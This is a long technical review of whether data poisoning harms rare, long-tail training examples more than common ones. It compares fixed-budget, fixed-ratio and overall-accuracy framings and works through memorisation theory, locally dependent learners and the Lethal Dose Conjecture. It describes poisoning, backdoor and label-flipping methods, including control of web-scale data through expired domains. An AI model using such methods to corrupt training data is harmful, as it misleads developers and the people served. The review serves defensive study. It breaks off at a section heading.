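# Whether data poisoning harms rare training examples more than common ones

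## Data poisoning, the long tail and three ways to compare attacks

Data poisoning means planting false or manipulated examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. A few kinds of example usually make up most of the training data, while many others appear only a handful of times each. Researchers call these rare kinds the long tail. Published studies disagree on whether poisoning harms the long tail more than common examples.

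*RPP* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned examples in unbalanced datasets, cites earlier work as showing that minority classes are particularly easy to poison. But Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) attacked image and text classifiers in *Fragile Giants* and found that the smallest groups were hard to poison. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) found no significant correlation between a group's size and how hard it was to attack.

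These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments use different definitions of rarity and hold different things equal between the rare target and the common one. Some fixed the number of planted examples, while others fixed the ratio of planted to clean examples. This choice can reverse which target appears to be harmed more.

### How poisoning works

A classifier is a model that assigns a label to an input, such as the name of an animal to a photograph. Developers train it on labelled examples. The training algorithm computes a score, called the loss, for how far the model's answers are from the labels, then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many thousands of times. The algorithm does not check whether the labels are true, so a mislabelled example shifts the model just as a correctly labelled one would.

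In the simplest form of poisoning, the attacker adds m examples to a training set of n clean ones, and the algorithm minimises the loss over all n + m. In another form, the attacker alters existing examples. Both require access to the data, which is often easy to get because developers collect large datasets from sources that nobody vets. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites a finding by Carlini and colleagues that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image dataset such as LAION-400M by buying expired web domains that the dataset still linked to. In a dataset of 400 million images, that is about 40,000 images, which is very few compared with the number of dog pictures but far more than the number of pictures of an obscure beetle.

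The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts poisoning attacks largely by the attacker's aim, starting with availability attacks, which lower accuracy on everything to make the model useless. A simple way to do this is label flipping, which gives ordinary inputs a wrong label, but it may require changing a large share of the training data. The model's owner will also usually notice the attack, because standard performance figures drop.

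A targeted attack, at the other extreme, is aimed at a single chosen input or a small fixed set of inputs. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who tampers with the training data so that the lender's model approves the loan.

Subpopulation attacks fall between the two. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who picks a group of similar inputs, such as people of one age band and ethnicity, and tries to make the model fail on all of them without changing its other answers. The model must also fail on members of the group the attacker has never seen. The attacker can define the group using annotations in the data or an algorithm that clusters similar examples.

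In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training examples that carry a trigger, such as a small patch on an image, and a label of the attacker's choosing. The model learns to associate the trigger with that label. It still handles ordinary inputs normally, but gives the planted answer when someone adds the patch to an image. Since the affected inputs are not a natural part of the data, common or rare, the question of rarity has to be about something else, such as the class whose examples the attacker chose to corrupt or a trigger that is itself an unusual word.

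### The long tail and four kinds of rarity

Real data can be lopsided. The North America Camera Trap Images dataset, for example, holds 3.7 million pictures of 48 kinds of animal, taken by automatic cameras. *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes* (Liu and Burghardt, 2026) reports that over half, about 2.1 million, show domestic cows. The paper puts five kinds of animal in the "head" of the distribution and 37 in the long tail. The remaining six have fewer than 20 images each. A classifier that got every picture of those six wrong could still be right on more than 99.99% of the collection, so high overall accuracy is weak evidence of accuracy on the tail.

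The species with fewer than 20 pictures are rare classes, meaning their labels have few examples. This kind of rarity is the easiest to find because it only requires counting labels. *StreetTree* (2026), a dataset of urban trees, has 3,333 species with ten samples or fewer, while the most common fifth of its species make up 97.70% of the data.

A common class can contain rare groups that label counts don't reveal. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*, point out that even when every class has the same number of images, the attributes within a class (colour, posture, lighting, background) still follow a long-tailed distribution. In one of their examples, most of the doves in the training data are white, so a classifier will be less confident about a brown dove, however many doves there are in total. The same applies to members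 of minority groups within the class "human", and much of the evidence on poisoning and rarity comes from attacks on such groups.

A single example can also be unusual in itself, even if its class is common. In a survey of memorisation research, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) show correctly labelled photographs of lobsters that resemble few others because the lobsters are partly hidden by background clutter. Some researchers treat this kind of oddity as the real meaning of the term, and *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) describes the essence of long-tailed data as "atypicality rather than mere frequency". *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (2021) separated the two notions in its experiments, with one set of atypical examples chosen by how often their kind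 occurs and another by how poorly they agree with the rest of the data.

Models trained on captioned images or web text have no fixed list of classes, so rarity usually refers to words or concepts. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) measured it by counting the captions that contain a concept's words and, separately, by running a tagging model over the images. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) plots a log-linear relation between a concept's frequency in captions and accuracy on that concept, in which accuracy rises by roughly the same amount each time the frequency is multiplied by a given factor. In the LAION-400M captions that *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) examined, words for objects, colours and food are generally more common than words for mental states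 or moral judgments, but it is unclear from the counts alone whether mental states and moral judgments are rarer or people just mention them less.

Li and colleagues complain that researchers often conflate different kinds of rarity, which is understandable because some datasets do not allow every kind to be studied. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) aimed to study unusual records and records with rare label combinations as separate pools. In one of its datasets, 354 of the 429 label combinations occurred exactly once, so rarity barely distinguished one combination from another, and the researchers had to use another measure. A second dataset had three classes and one label per record, so it had no rare combinations to study.

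These differences matter for poisoning because an attacker who flips labels in a rare class leaves few correct examples to show the model what the class looks like. Flipped labels on brown doves are less of a problem in this respect, because the model can still learn from thousands of correctly labelled white doves.

Li and colleagues distinguish unusual examples from wrong ones. They compare their cluttered pictures of lobsters with a picture of a crab labelled "lobster", and argue that the two kinds need opposite treatment. Label flipping produces errors like the mislabelled crab. *SoK* (2023), a review of work on memorisation, notes that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare groups at training time. If so, the tail is a good place to hide poison, regardless of how much damage it does there.

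### Measuring the damage

Jagielski and colleagues score an attack on a group G with two figures. Let f be the clean model, meaning the one that the same training would have produced without the poison, and let f′ be the poisoned model. Then, for an input x whose true label is y:

Target damage = P[f(x) = y, given x in G] − P[f′(x) = y, given x in G]

Collateral damage = P[f(x) = y, given x outside G] − P[f′(x) = y, given x outside G]

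Here P is the probability of a correct answer on a new example, which researchers estimate from a test set held out from training. If accuracy on the group falls from 90% to 60%, the target damage is 0.3, or 30 percentage points. Jagielski and colleagues measure the rise in errors instead, which gives the same number. An attacker who wants to stay hidden tries to cause high target damage and almost no collateral damage.

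An attacker cannot always make a model fail on one group without harming its predictions for others. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, an earlier workshop paper by Jagielski, Hand and Oprea, illustrates this with two clusters of points and a linear classifier, which can only separate classes with a straight line. An attacker could make the classifier fail on one cluster without harming any other prediction. No line could misclassify the other cluster without changing the predictions for a significant fraction of the remaining points.

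The two figures combine into the loss that the model's owner would measure. If the group makes up a share w of the data, then:

Fall in overall accuracy = w × target damage + (1 − w) × collateral damage

With w at 1% and no collateral damage, a 50-point collapse within the group lowers overall accuracy by half a point.

Target damage is a noisy measure for very rare groups. When a test set contains ten members of a group, each changed answer moves the result by ten percentage points. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 10 or more than 100 examples, and when they split data into 400 clusters, some clusters had no test examples. Experiments therefore provide the least evidence about the rarest groups.

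The strength of an attack on a group also needs a number. The poisoning ratio is:

α = poisoned examples in the group ÷ clean examples in the group

At α = 2, the group's training data contains two poisoned examples for every clean one. Jagielski and colleagues reach this ratio by adding examples, so a group of 100 keeps its 100 clean examples and gains 200 poisoned ones. Gupta and colleagues flip labels within the existing data, so 67 of the 100 examples become poisoned and 33 stay clean. Two thirds of the group's examples are poisoned in both designs, but flipping labels also removes most of the clean examples.

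### Three comparisons

Suppose an attacker adds 100 mislabelled photographs to the camera-trap data. Nobody has reported such an attack. The poisoning ratio would be above 5 if the photographs targeted a species with 19 clean images, but about 0.00005 if they targeted cows. This is a fixed-budget comparison, in which the rare and common targets receive the same number of poisoned examples. It matters to an attacker who has a limited supply and wants to know where it would do the most damage.

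In a variant, Rose and colleagues look for the smallest poisoned set that causes half of a group to be misclassified, and they express its size as a share of the whole clean dataset. This belongs with the fixed-budget comparisons because the denominator is the whole dataset, not the group. A group that needs fewer poisoned examples therefore counts as easier to attack, whatever its size.

In a fixed-ratio comparison, both targets have the same α. At α = 1, the species with 19 images receives 19 false ones and the cows receive 2.1 million. People in an affected group would want this comparison because it shows how badly the model will serve them if a given proportion of the data about them is false. Gupta and colleagues designed their experiments this way, and NIST assumes the same scaling when it describes subpopulation attacks as using a number of poisoned samples "proportional to the subpopulation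 size". The drawback is that a rare group gets very few poisoned examples in absolute terms, so an attack on it may fail because of that small number rather than because of anything about rare groups themselves.

The overall-accuracy comparison ranks attacks by how much accuracy the model loses on the whole distribution, which is what its owner would want to know when judging the threat to the product. Attacks on common targets rank higher almost automatically, because those targets make up more of the distribution. Complete failure on the species with 19 images would lower overall accuracy by about 0.0005 of a percentage point, whereas a one-point fall on cows lowers it by more than half a point. An attack on the tail can rank as high only if it also reduces accuracy well beyond its target.

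### Two opposing intuitions

The reason to expect poisoning to harm rare groups more is that they have few clean examples to outvote the poison. If a learner gives every member of a group the label that most of that group's training examples carry, a group with 10 clean examples switches to the false label after 11 poisoned ones, while a group with 10,000 switches after 10,001. Jagielski and colleagues proved a similar result for learners that decide group by group. However, the attacker's advantage against rare groups is only in budget, the number of poisoned examples needed. It disappears at a fixed ratio of poisoned to clean examples, α, because an α slightly above 1 is enough in either group.

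The opposing intuition is that a model, unlike that imaginary learner, may never learn a rare group as a group. Trained on three brown doves among thousands of white ones, it may recognise a brown dove by its shape, as it would any other dove, without representing brown doves separately. If an attacker then mislabels a few brown doves, the model can fit those pictures individually, or fail to fit them, and still label other brown doves correctly. Gupta and colleagues offer this explanation for why their smallest groups resisted poisoning, though they infer it from the low damage and did not test it separately.

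They also illustrate how this could happen. They generated artificial clusters of points in a plane, poisoned one cluster at α = 2, and observed how the line that a model draws between its two classes changed. A simple model's line barely moved, because correctly labelled points in neighbouring clusters kept it in place, but a larger neural network bent its line around the poisoned cluster. So how much a rare group's neighbours protect it may depend on the model, and this protection may weaken as models gain the capacity to memorise, meaning to get an example right only because it or a near copy was in the training data. According to Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), a model may have to memorise in this sense to predict well on the tail.

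Both intuitions can be true of the same group. Eleven false examples outnumber the ten clean ones but may not change the model's answers for other members of the group.

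## Theory: learners that treat each group separately

A proof shows that a few false examples can outweigh the correct ones in a rare group, but it covers only learners that treat each group separately. It builds on a model of data from *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, a paper Vitaly Feldman wrote to explain why neural networks fit even training labels that look useless or clearly wrong.

### Why low error on the tail requires memorisation

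Feldman treats data as a mixture of many separate groups, each with its own share of the data and a single correct label for all its members. The learner does not know the shares in advance, though it may know their general pattern, such as a few large groups and thousands of tiny ones. For many groups, it must see at least one member to work out the label.

Suppose a group appears exactly once among n training examples. If the group is an outlier that will hardly ever turn up again, ignoring its label costs almost nothing. If its share of the data is around 1/n, ignoring the label adds about 1/n to the error rate. One example is not enough to tell these cases apart, so what matters is the average share of the groups that appear once:

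τ₁ = E[a²(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹] ÷ E[a(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here a is the share of a randomly drawn group and E is an average over the possible shares. Each share is weighted by a(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹ because the chance of seeing a group exactly once is proportional to that term. Feldman proves that a learner's expected error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least τ₁ for each example that is the only one seen from its group and whose label the learner fails to fit.

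Failing to fit examples that are the only ones from their group can greatly increase a learner's error rate. For example, if the shares of 50,000 groups follow Zipf's law, meaning that the share of the i-th largest is proportional to 1/i, then about 17% of the examples in a training set of 50,000 are the only ones from their group. With ten equally common classes, a learner that does not fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner, which is about 15%. The increase depends on how the shares of the rare groups are distributed. If all of these shares were far below 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, ignoring single examples would add almost no errors.

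Fitting these labels takes memorisation, which Feldman measures for a training example with input x and label y:

Memorisation = P[model answers y on x, trained with the example] − P[model answers y on x, trained without it]

When a poisoned example is the only one from its group, a learner tuned for long-tailed data will fit the false label as it would a true one, as long as the observed label is more likely than any other to be correct. In a group with many correct labels, the learner can infer the right answer from the correct labels and does not need to memorise the false one.

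One way to resist poisoning is to train so that changing a single example never shifts any prediction's probability by more than a set amount. This also caps memorisation, which can increase error. Feldman compares two populations with 5,000 groups each. Capping memorisation at one half adds about 1.5 percentage points of error in the population with 50,000 training examples and 3.5 in the one with 10,000.

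### The test on image data

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for these effects in real networks. Measuring memorisation directly would take millions of training runs, because it requires retraining many times without each example. Instead, they trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, giving each network a random 70% of the training images. They could then compare the networks trained on any given image with those trained without it. They did the same with 2,000 networks on the larger ImageNet collection and 4,000 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

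On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen images lowered it by 2.6. The difference is modest, and it does not show that memorised images specifically improve accuracy on their own rare groups.

In a second analysis, which came closer to testing that claim, Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer on one test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 test images, 774 of which were paired with only one training image. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet but only 35 in MNIST, which fits the theory because MNIST's digits vary little and have many examples each.

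They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images in those pairs. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounted for nearly all of the fall in overall accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Some of the effect comes from how the dataset was assembled, since the strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of these were similar-looking images from different sets of photographs.

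This is good evidence that networks memorise unusual examples and gain accuracy from it, but weaker evidence about poisoning a demographic group, because a memorised image usually helped with only one test image. The groups in the theory may therefore be much narrower than a group such as people of one age band and ethnicity. Feldman writes that they need not match human categories, because they depend on how the learning algorithm represents the data. A false label on one unusual photograph might mislead a network only about a few similar photographs.

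Later work has mostly extended the theory. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test it on language tasks, and Li and colleagues count the results as support. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) models each group as a bell-shaped cloud of points. In this model, a linear classifier could not get its error below a certain level, but a nonlinear one with the capacity to memorise could. The gap between them narrowed as the tail got shorter.

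The most direct challenge is from Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They gave every training image an additional random label and penalised the network if its internal features made that label predictable, which is possible only if the features identify individual images. Suppressing memorisation this way raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5%, to 68.5%, but even a mild penalty lowered it on CIFAR-100. They suggest that memorisation helps when a dataset samples the world too sparsely, which is close to Feldman's argument. The ImageNet gain is also an average, so accuracy on rare images could still have fallen.

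Language models provide another counterexample of a sort. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), models trained to imitate a larger model memorised about 2.4 times less of a web-text dataset than models with standard fine-tuning, and they generalised better. But this result is about memorising text, whereas Feldman's theorem is about labels. These results don't contradict the theorem, which holds under its assumptions, but Li and colleagues point out that it is still an open question how far those assumptions fit typical datasets.

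### Locally dependent learners

Jagielski and colleagues simplified Feldman's model to prove a result about poisoning. Their version has k groups that do not overlap, and the learner receives a function that maps each input to its group. The learner outputs one label for each group. It is locally dependent if its label for a group depends only on the labels of the training examples in that group.

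Gupta and colleagues use a looser definition, adapted from Feldman's. A learner is δ-local if its predictions on any training example differ by at most δ from its predictions on new members of the same group. With two possible labels, this difference is the gap between the probability of predicting a given label for the training example and the probability of predicting it for new members. When δ = 0, the learner treats all members of the group alike.

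Gupta and colleagues write that δ = 0 recovers the earlier definition, but this condition alone is not enough, because a learner could give all the members of a group the same label and still choose that label by looking at a neighbouring group. Both proofs also require a learner that can label each group freely and that minimises the number of training errors.

With those assumptions, the learner has to predict the majority label in each group. Suppose a group has c correctly labelled examples and an attacker adds p with the other label. Predicting the correct label then produces p training errors in that group, while predicting the false one produces c. Nothing changes in any other group. As soon as p is greater than c, the learner predicts the false label for every member of the group, including those not in the training data. Target damage jumps from zero to 100 percentage points, with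 no collateral damage.

If the attacker flips existing labels instead, f flips leave c − f correct labels, so the group switches once f is greater than c/2. In both designs, the threshold is a poisoning ratio just above 1.

Natural labelling errors lower the threshold because they already count towards the false label. If 10 labels in a group of 100 were wrong from the start, 81 added examples would be enough.

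### Two theorems and their probability bounds

In the first of Theorem 7.1's two parts, Jagielski and colleagues show that for any dataset of n examples in k groups, an attack of at most n/k examples changes the output of every locally dependent learner with probability above one half. The attacker copies the smallest group, which has at most n/k examples, and flips the labels in the copy. Strictly, this only ties the vote between the original and flipped labels, and the attacker needs one more example to break the tie.

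According to the second part, if the smallest group makes up a share w of the distribution, an attack using fewer than 2wn examples succeeds with probability at least 1 − exp(−wn/2).

Theorem 1 of Gupta and colleagues applies to any group, not just the smallest, and to attackers who flip existing labels. An attack of 2wn flips on a group with share w succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−9wn/5) when δ = 0.

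The two exponents differ, but not because of anything about the learners. In both theorems the only uncertainty is how many examples of the group happen to be in the training set. Call this number X. Its average is wn, and a standard result called the Chernoff bound limits how often X is far above average:

P[X > (1 + t)wn] < exp(−t²wn ÷ (2 + t))

An attacker who adds 2wn examples outvotes the group unless X reaches 2wn. This corresponds to t = 1, so the chance of failure is below exp(−wn/3). Jagielski and colleagues state a somewhat stronger guarantee, exp(−wn/2), because their appendix has 2t in the denominator where the bound should have 2 + t.

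An attacker who flips labels needs to flip only half the group's labels. A budget of 2wn flips is therefore enough unless X reaches 4wn, so t = 3 and we get exp(−9wn/5), the bound that Gupta and colleagues give. But a typical group contains only about wn examples, so an attacker could not flip 2wn of its labels and would not need to. With a more realistic budget of wn flips, t = 1 and the guarantee is the same as for adding 2wn examples.

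The table gives the guarantees for groups of different expected sizes. The last column is the actual probability that a group in a training set of 100,000 examples has no more than twice its expected number.

| Expected examples in the group (wn) | Jagielski and colleagues, as printed | Jagielski and colleagues, corrected | Gupta and colleagues | Actual probability that X ≤ 2wn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
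| 1 | 39% | 28% | 83% | 92% |
| 5 | 92% | 81% | 99.99% | 98.6% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 96.4% | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

The guarantees are weakest for the smallest groups because wn is in the exponent, but these groups are still vulnerable to attack. The size of a tiny group varies a lot relative to its average, and the Chernoff bound exaggerates the risk this creates for the attacker. When a group has more examples than expected, the attacker needs only a few more too. If the attacker can count the group's c clean examples, adding c + 1 false ones always suffices. A group with an expected size of 1 has no clean examples in about 37% of training sets, and in those sets a single false example decides its label.

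### A worked example

In a hypothetical training set of 100,000 correctly labeled examples, one common group has 20,000 examples and many rare groups have 100 each. An attacker can add 150 examples, and the learner is locally dependent.

| | Rare group of 100 | Common group of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of 150 poisoned examples | α = 1.5, group flips | α = 0.0075, no effect |
| Effect of α = 1.5 | 150 examples, group flips | 30,000 examples, group flips |
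| Effect of α = 0.5 | 50 examples, no effect | 10,000 examples, no effect |
| Fewest examples that flip the group | 101 | 20,001 |
| Overall accuracy lost if it flips | 0.1 points | 20 points |
| Overall accuracy lost per 1,000 poisoned examples, at the threshold | 0.99 points | 1.00 points |

In the fixed-budget comparison, the attack succeeds completely against the rare group and has no effect on the common group. In the fixed-ratio comparison, the attack is equally effective against both groups at every ratio.

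The overall-accuracy comparison is almost a tie as well, once an attack passes its threshold. Flipping a group with share w costs the model w of its accuracy and costs the attacker about wn examples, which comes to 1/n per example whatever the group's size. With 20,001 poisoned examples, an attacker could flip the common group and lower overall accuracy by 20 points, or flip 198 rare groups and lower it by 19.8. With only 150, the common group is out of reach, so an attacker who wants to reduce overall accuracy at all has to go for the tail, and gains just 0.1 points. (An attacker who flips existing labels could manage two rare groups with 150 changes, at 51 each.)

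The tie at a fixed ratio holds only if the labels in both groups are equally consistent. If the common group had 10,050 labels of one kind and 9,950 of the other, 101 poisoned examples would flip it, at α of about 0.005. The attacker would gain little, because accuracy on the group would fall only from 50.25% to 49.75%. But a group with some wrong labels flips at a lower ratio than a clean one, and Feldman writes that in most benchmark datasets only relatively atypical examples are mislabelled. If that is right, rare groups could be somewhat easier to flip even at a fixed ratio.

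### Which learners fit the assumption

Jagielski and colleagues cite Feldman's analysis when they list nearest-neighbour classifiers, mixture models, and linear models with more parameters than data points as locally dependent, but that analysis does not establish everything the theorems require.

Feldman considers a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. If every group is compact and far from the others, one example determines the prediction for its whole group. He proves a similar result for linear classifiers when the data have very many dimensions and the groups point in nearly perpendicular directions. In his example, the number of dimensions that guarantees this grows roughly with the square of the number of training examples. The proof also covers only groups with a single training example, so it does not apply to a group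 with 101 false labels and 100 true ones.

More importantly, Feldman assumes that all members of a group have the same label, and poisoning deliberately breaks this assumption. Suppose a network fits every training label in a poisoned group, giving the false answer on poisoned examples and the correct answer on clean ones. If it gives the false answer on a new member with probability q, its behaviour there differs by 1 − q from its behaviour on the poisoned examples and by q from its behaviour on the clean ones. At least one of these gaps is one half or more, so δ, which bounds both, must be at least one half.

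This is a problem for the argument that memorisation makes models vulnerable. Gupta and colleagues reason that larger models memorise more, so they behave more locally and are therefore easier to poison. But a network that memorises each conflicting label separately is not treating the group as a unit. The attack works only if the network also predicts the false labels for new members of the group, and memorisation alone does not guarantee that.

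Some of these results change for a nearest-neighbour classifier. If 150 false examples are spread through a group in the same way as the clean ones, the closest example to a new member is false with probability 150/250, or 60%, in the rare group and 150/20,150, or 0.7%, in the common one. A fixed budget of false examples therefore still raises the error rate more in the rare group, and a fixed ratio of false to clean examples still raises it equally in both. But there is no longer a threshold, and attacking the common group now lowers overall accuracy more, by 0.15 percentage points against 0.06. The loss from attacking the rare group is smaller because most of the false examples there affect members that other false examples already mislead.

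If a nearest-neighbour learner takes a vote among the 500 nearest examples, its predictions for a group of 100 examples also depend on labels from other groups. Local dependence therefore fails first for the smallest groups.

Proofs for neural networks are scarcer. Jagielski and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Mingchen Li, Mahdi Soltanolkotabi and Samet Oymak, which shows that certain wide, shallow networks assign one label to each cluster if there is not too much label noise. An attacker who supplies most of a group's labels may well violate that condition. Feldman says only that deep networks are likely to behave this way, because their last internal layer has some of the properties of nearest-neighbour and linear classifiers. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge the gap, noting that no group in their experiments fell to 0% accuracy even at α = 2.

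The training method may also matter. Feldman and Zhang kept a trained network's features fixed and retrained only the last layer on random subsets of CIFAR-100. Only 38 images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. This suggests that most memorisation happens in the features, and that a model with fixed features may be much less local. However, the features came from a network that had already seen every image, so the result does not show how a new last layer would handle false labels.

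There is also some evidence that networks do not store examples separately. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained image networks on random labels or random pixels, so there was no shared pattern to learn. Even so, the networks could need to see each example fewer times to memorise them all as the dataset grew. Adding entries to a lookup table with one independent entry per example would not make the others easier to store. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that networks can combine what they memorise about different rare examples, which would let labels in one group affect predictions in another.

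The tie at a fixed ratio is the result most at risk if networks are only partly local. Suppose that correct labels in similar groups add 500 votes for the right answer in each group. The rare group of 100 then flips only after 601 poisoned examples, a ratio of about 6, while the common group flips after 20,501, a ratio of 1.03. At α = 1.5, the common group would flip and the rare one would not. The rare group would still need far fewer poisoned examples to flip, but 150 would no longer be enough. Each poisoned example would reduce overall accuracy about six times as much in the common group as in the rare one.

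Gupta and colleagues expect their theorem to hold approximately when δ is small, but they do not prove it. Even a small δ would allow such outside votes, because it requires only that a group's members get similar predictions, wherever those predictions come from. Outside votes could also help the attacker. If a rare group's closest neighbours mostly carry the false label, its predictions might flip before its own false labels outnumber the true ones.

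## Theory: limits that hold for other learners

A learner that also draws on similar groups can still be right about a group in which poisoned examples outnumber clean ones. But several results still limit how much poison such a learner can withstand, because they depend on assumptions about the data or the attacker's goal, not about how the learner divides up its training set.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

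Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed that the harder a prediction is to learn, the less poison it can tolerate. For a given input, let s be the smallest number of clean training examples with which some learner gets that input right with at least a set probability. The conjecture is that in a training set of n examples, an attacker who changes about n/s of them, up to a constant factor, can reduce any learner to random guessing on that input. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can add and remove examples.

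Intuitively, if n/s of the n examples are false, a learner that needs s examples to understand the task will often get at least one false example. A random draw of s examples contains one false example on average, and only about 37% of draws contain none.

If a group makes up a share w of the data and a learner can find out the group's label only from its members, the learner must see at least one of them. A sample of 1/w examples includes a member with a probability of about 63%, so s is about 1/w and the lethal dose is about wn, the group's expected number of clean examples. The mixture theorems give the same scaling, so a rare group is again more vulnerable in a fixed-budget comparison but not in a fixed-ratio one.

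Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three artificial problems. In the first, m equally common inputs have unrelated labels, so the learner can only memorise them. Learning takes about m examples, and n/m changes defeat any learner. In the second, the examples already form k perfect clusters, and the learner only has to match clusters to names. This takes about k examples, and about n/k changes prevent it. The third has k equally common classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of examples.

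None of these problems compares a rare group with a common one, but two more general theorems in the same paper allow that comparison. Suppose the data in two possible worlds differ only in the label of a group with share w. Telling the worlds apart takes at least about 1/w examples, and an attacker who changes wn examples on average can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other, so that no learner can be right in both. The limit is therefore proven for every learner when the rest of the data gives no clue to the group's label. It is still a conjecture for ordinary problems such as recognising photographs, where nobody knows s.

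The rest of the data often does give clues. A learner that has seen white doves may need few or no brown ones to recognise a brown dove. Suppose that, with a training set of 100,000, it can recognise the members of a group of 100 after seeing only 200 examples from the whole dataset, because other groups provide most of what it needs. The dose rises from about 100 to about 500, or five poisoned examples for every clean one in the group. A group of 20,000 gains little from this, since five random examples are already likely to include a member. At a fixed ratio of poisoned to clean examples, the rare group would now be the harder target.

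A common class can also contain fragile inputs. In the problem where the classes form bell-shaped clouds, the amount of poison an attacker needs depends on how much further the input is from the second-nearest class centre than from the nearest. The attacker needs about 17 times as much poison when that difference is 2 standard deviations as when it is 0.1. All the classes in this problem are the same size, so rarity doesn't explain the difference in poison needed.

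The conjectured limit applies to the best possible defence, and an ordinary model may fail with far fewer poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues describe a method that comes within a constant factor of the limit if a sufficiently data-efficient learner is available. It splits the training set into about n/s parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote, so that one poisoned example can corrupt only one vote. When they used altered copies of the training images to reduce the data each model needed, the number of poisoned examples the vote could provably withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on a set of traffic signs.

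The dose of poison that works on one input may not be enough for a group, because the attacker chooses the poison for that input and it may do nothing to the group's other members. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) raises this objection to applying the conjecture to attacks on overall accuracy, and Rose and colleagues raise it for attacks on groups. The objection matters little for a tight cluster whose members all get the same prediction. But the dose for one person could seriously underestimate the dose needed for a group defined by age band and ethnicity, whose members may have little else in common.

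### The worst case for targeted poisoning

In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) asked how much error an attacker can force by replacing up to a share η of the training examples after seeing the test input. The error is the probability, over a randomly drawn test input, that some such replacement makes the learner get that input wrong.

If some available classifier is perfect on clean data, the best achievable error is roughly proportional to dη, where d is the VC dimension of the learning problem, the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner can keep the error below 42dη, and that on some distribution every learner has an error of at least dη/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller.

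The distribution behind the lower bound does consist mostly of rare inputs, counted by number rather than by probability. It has d − 1 light points, each with a share of η/2, and one heavy point that takes up the rest. For example, with 100,000 training examples, η = 0.1% and d = 101, the heavy point accounts for 95% of the data, and each of the 100 light points has about 50 examples. An attacker with 100 replacements can almost always relabel every example of whichever light point is the target, but has too few to threaten the heavy point. The learner then cannot recover the target's true label, because the labels of the other points carry no information about it. Averaged over all possible labellings, the learner does no better than chance on the light points, which adds up to an error of about 2.5%.

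So all the damage in this proof falls on the tail, where the weight of each point is matched to the attacker's budget. If the light points had several times as many examples, the attacker could not overwrite them. If they were much lighter, the same number of them would make up less of the data, and errors on them would add less to the total. The result holds for a fixed budget and a distribution that Hanneke and colleagues chose for its difficulty, and it does not show that real tails look like this. The attacker also prepares different poison for each test input, so the 2.5% is not the accuracy that any one poisoned model would lose. A single set of 100 replacements could overwrite only about two of the light points.

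The learner that achieves the upper bound also takes a vote among models trained on separate parts of the training set, each with about 1/(7η) examples. A light point appears in only about one in 14 of these parts, so most of the models are trained without it. The guarantee relies on keeping the total share of such inputs small and does not protect them individually.

Poisoning does more harm when labels are noisy. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, dropped the assumption that a perfect classifier exists and found that the unavoidable extra error grows with √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. In their argument, a learner must guess the toss of a biased coin from earlier tosses, some of which an attacker has altered. As the coin's probability of heads rises from slightly below one half to slightly above it, the learner must switch from guessing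 tails to guessing heads, and near the switch a small change in the data has a large effect on its guess. If the attacker alters a share η of the tosses, the extra error is on the order of √η.

With d equally common coins, an attacker who concentrates on one of them can alter a fraction of about dη of its tosses. Ignoring constants, altering 1% of a coin's tosses adds about 10% error, compared with 1% when labels are consistent. Rarity matters here only because a fixed budget covers a larger share of a rarer coin's tosses.

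The proof also shows why similar groups can protect one another. Chornomaz and colleagues could not treat each coin as a separate problem, because a learner might infer one coin's bias from the others. To rule this out, they drew the biases independently at random. These connections remain in real data, so the bound may overstate the danger to a rare group that resembles common ones.

### The smallest protected group

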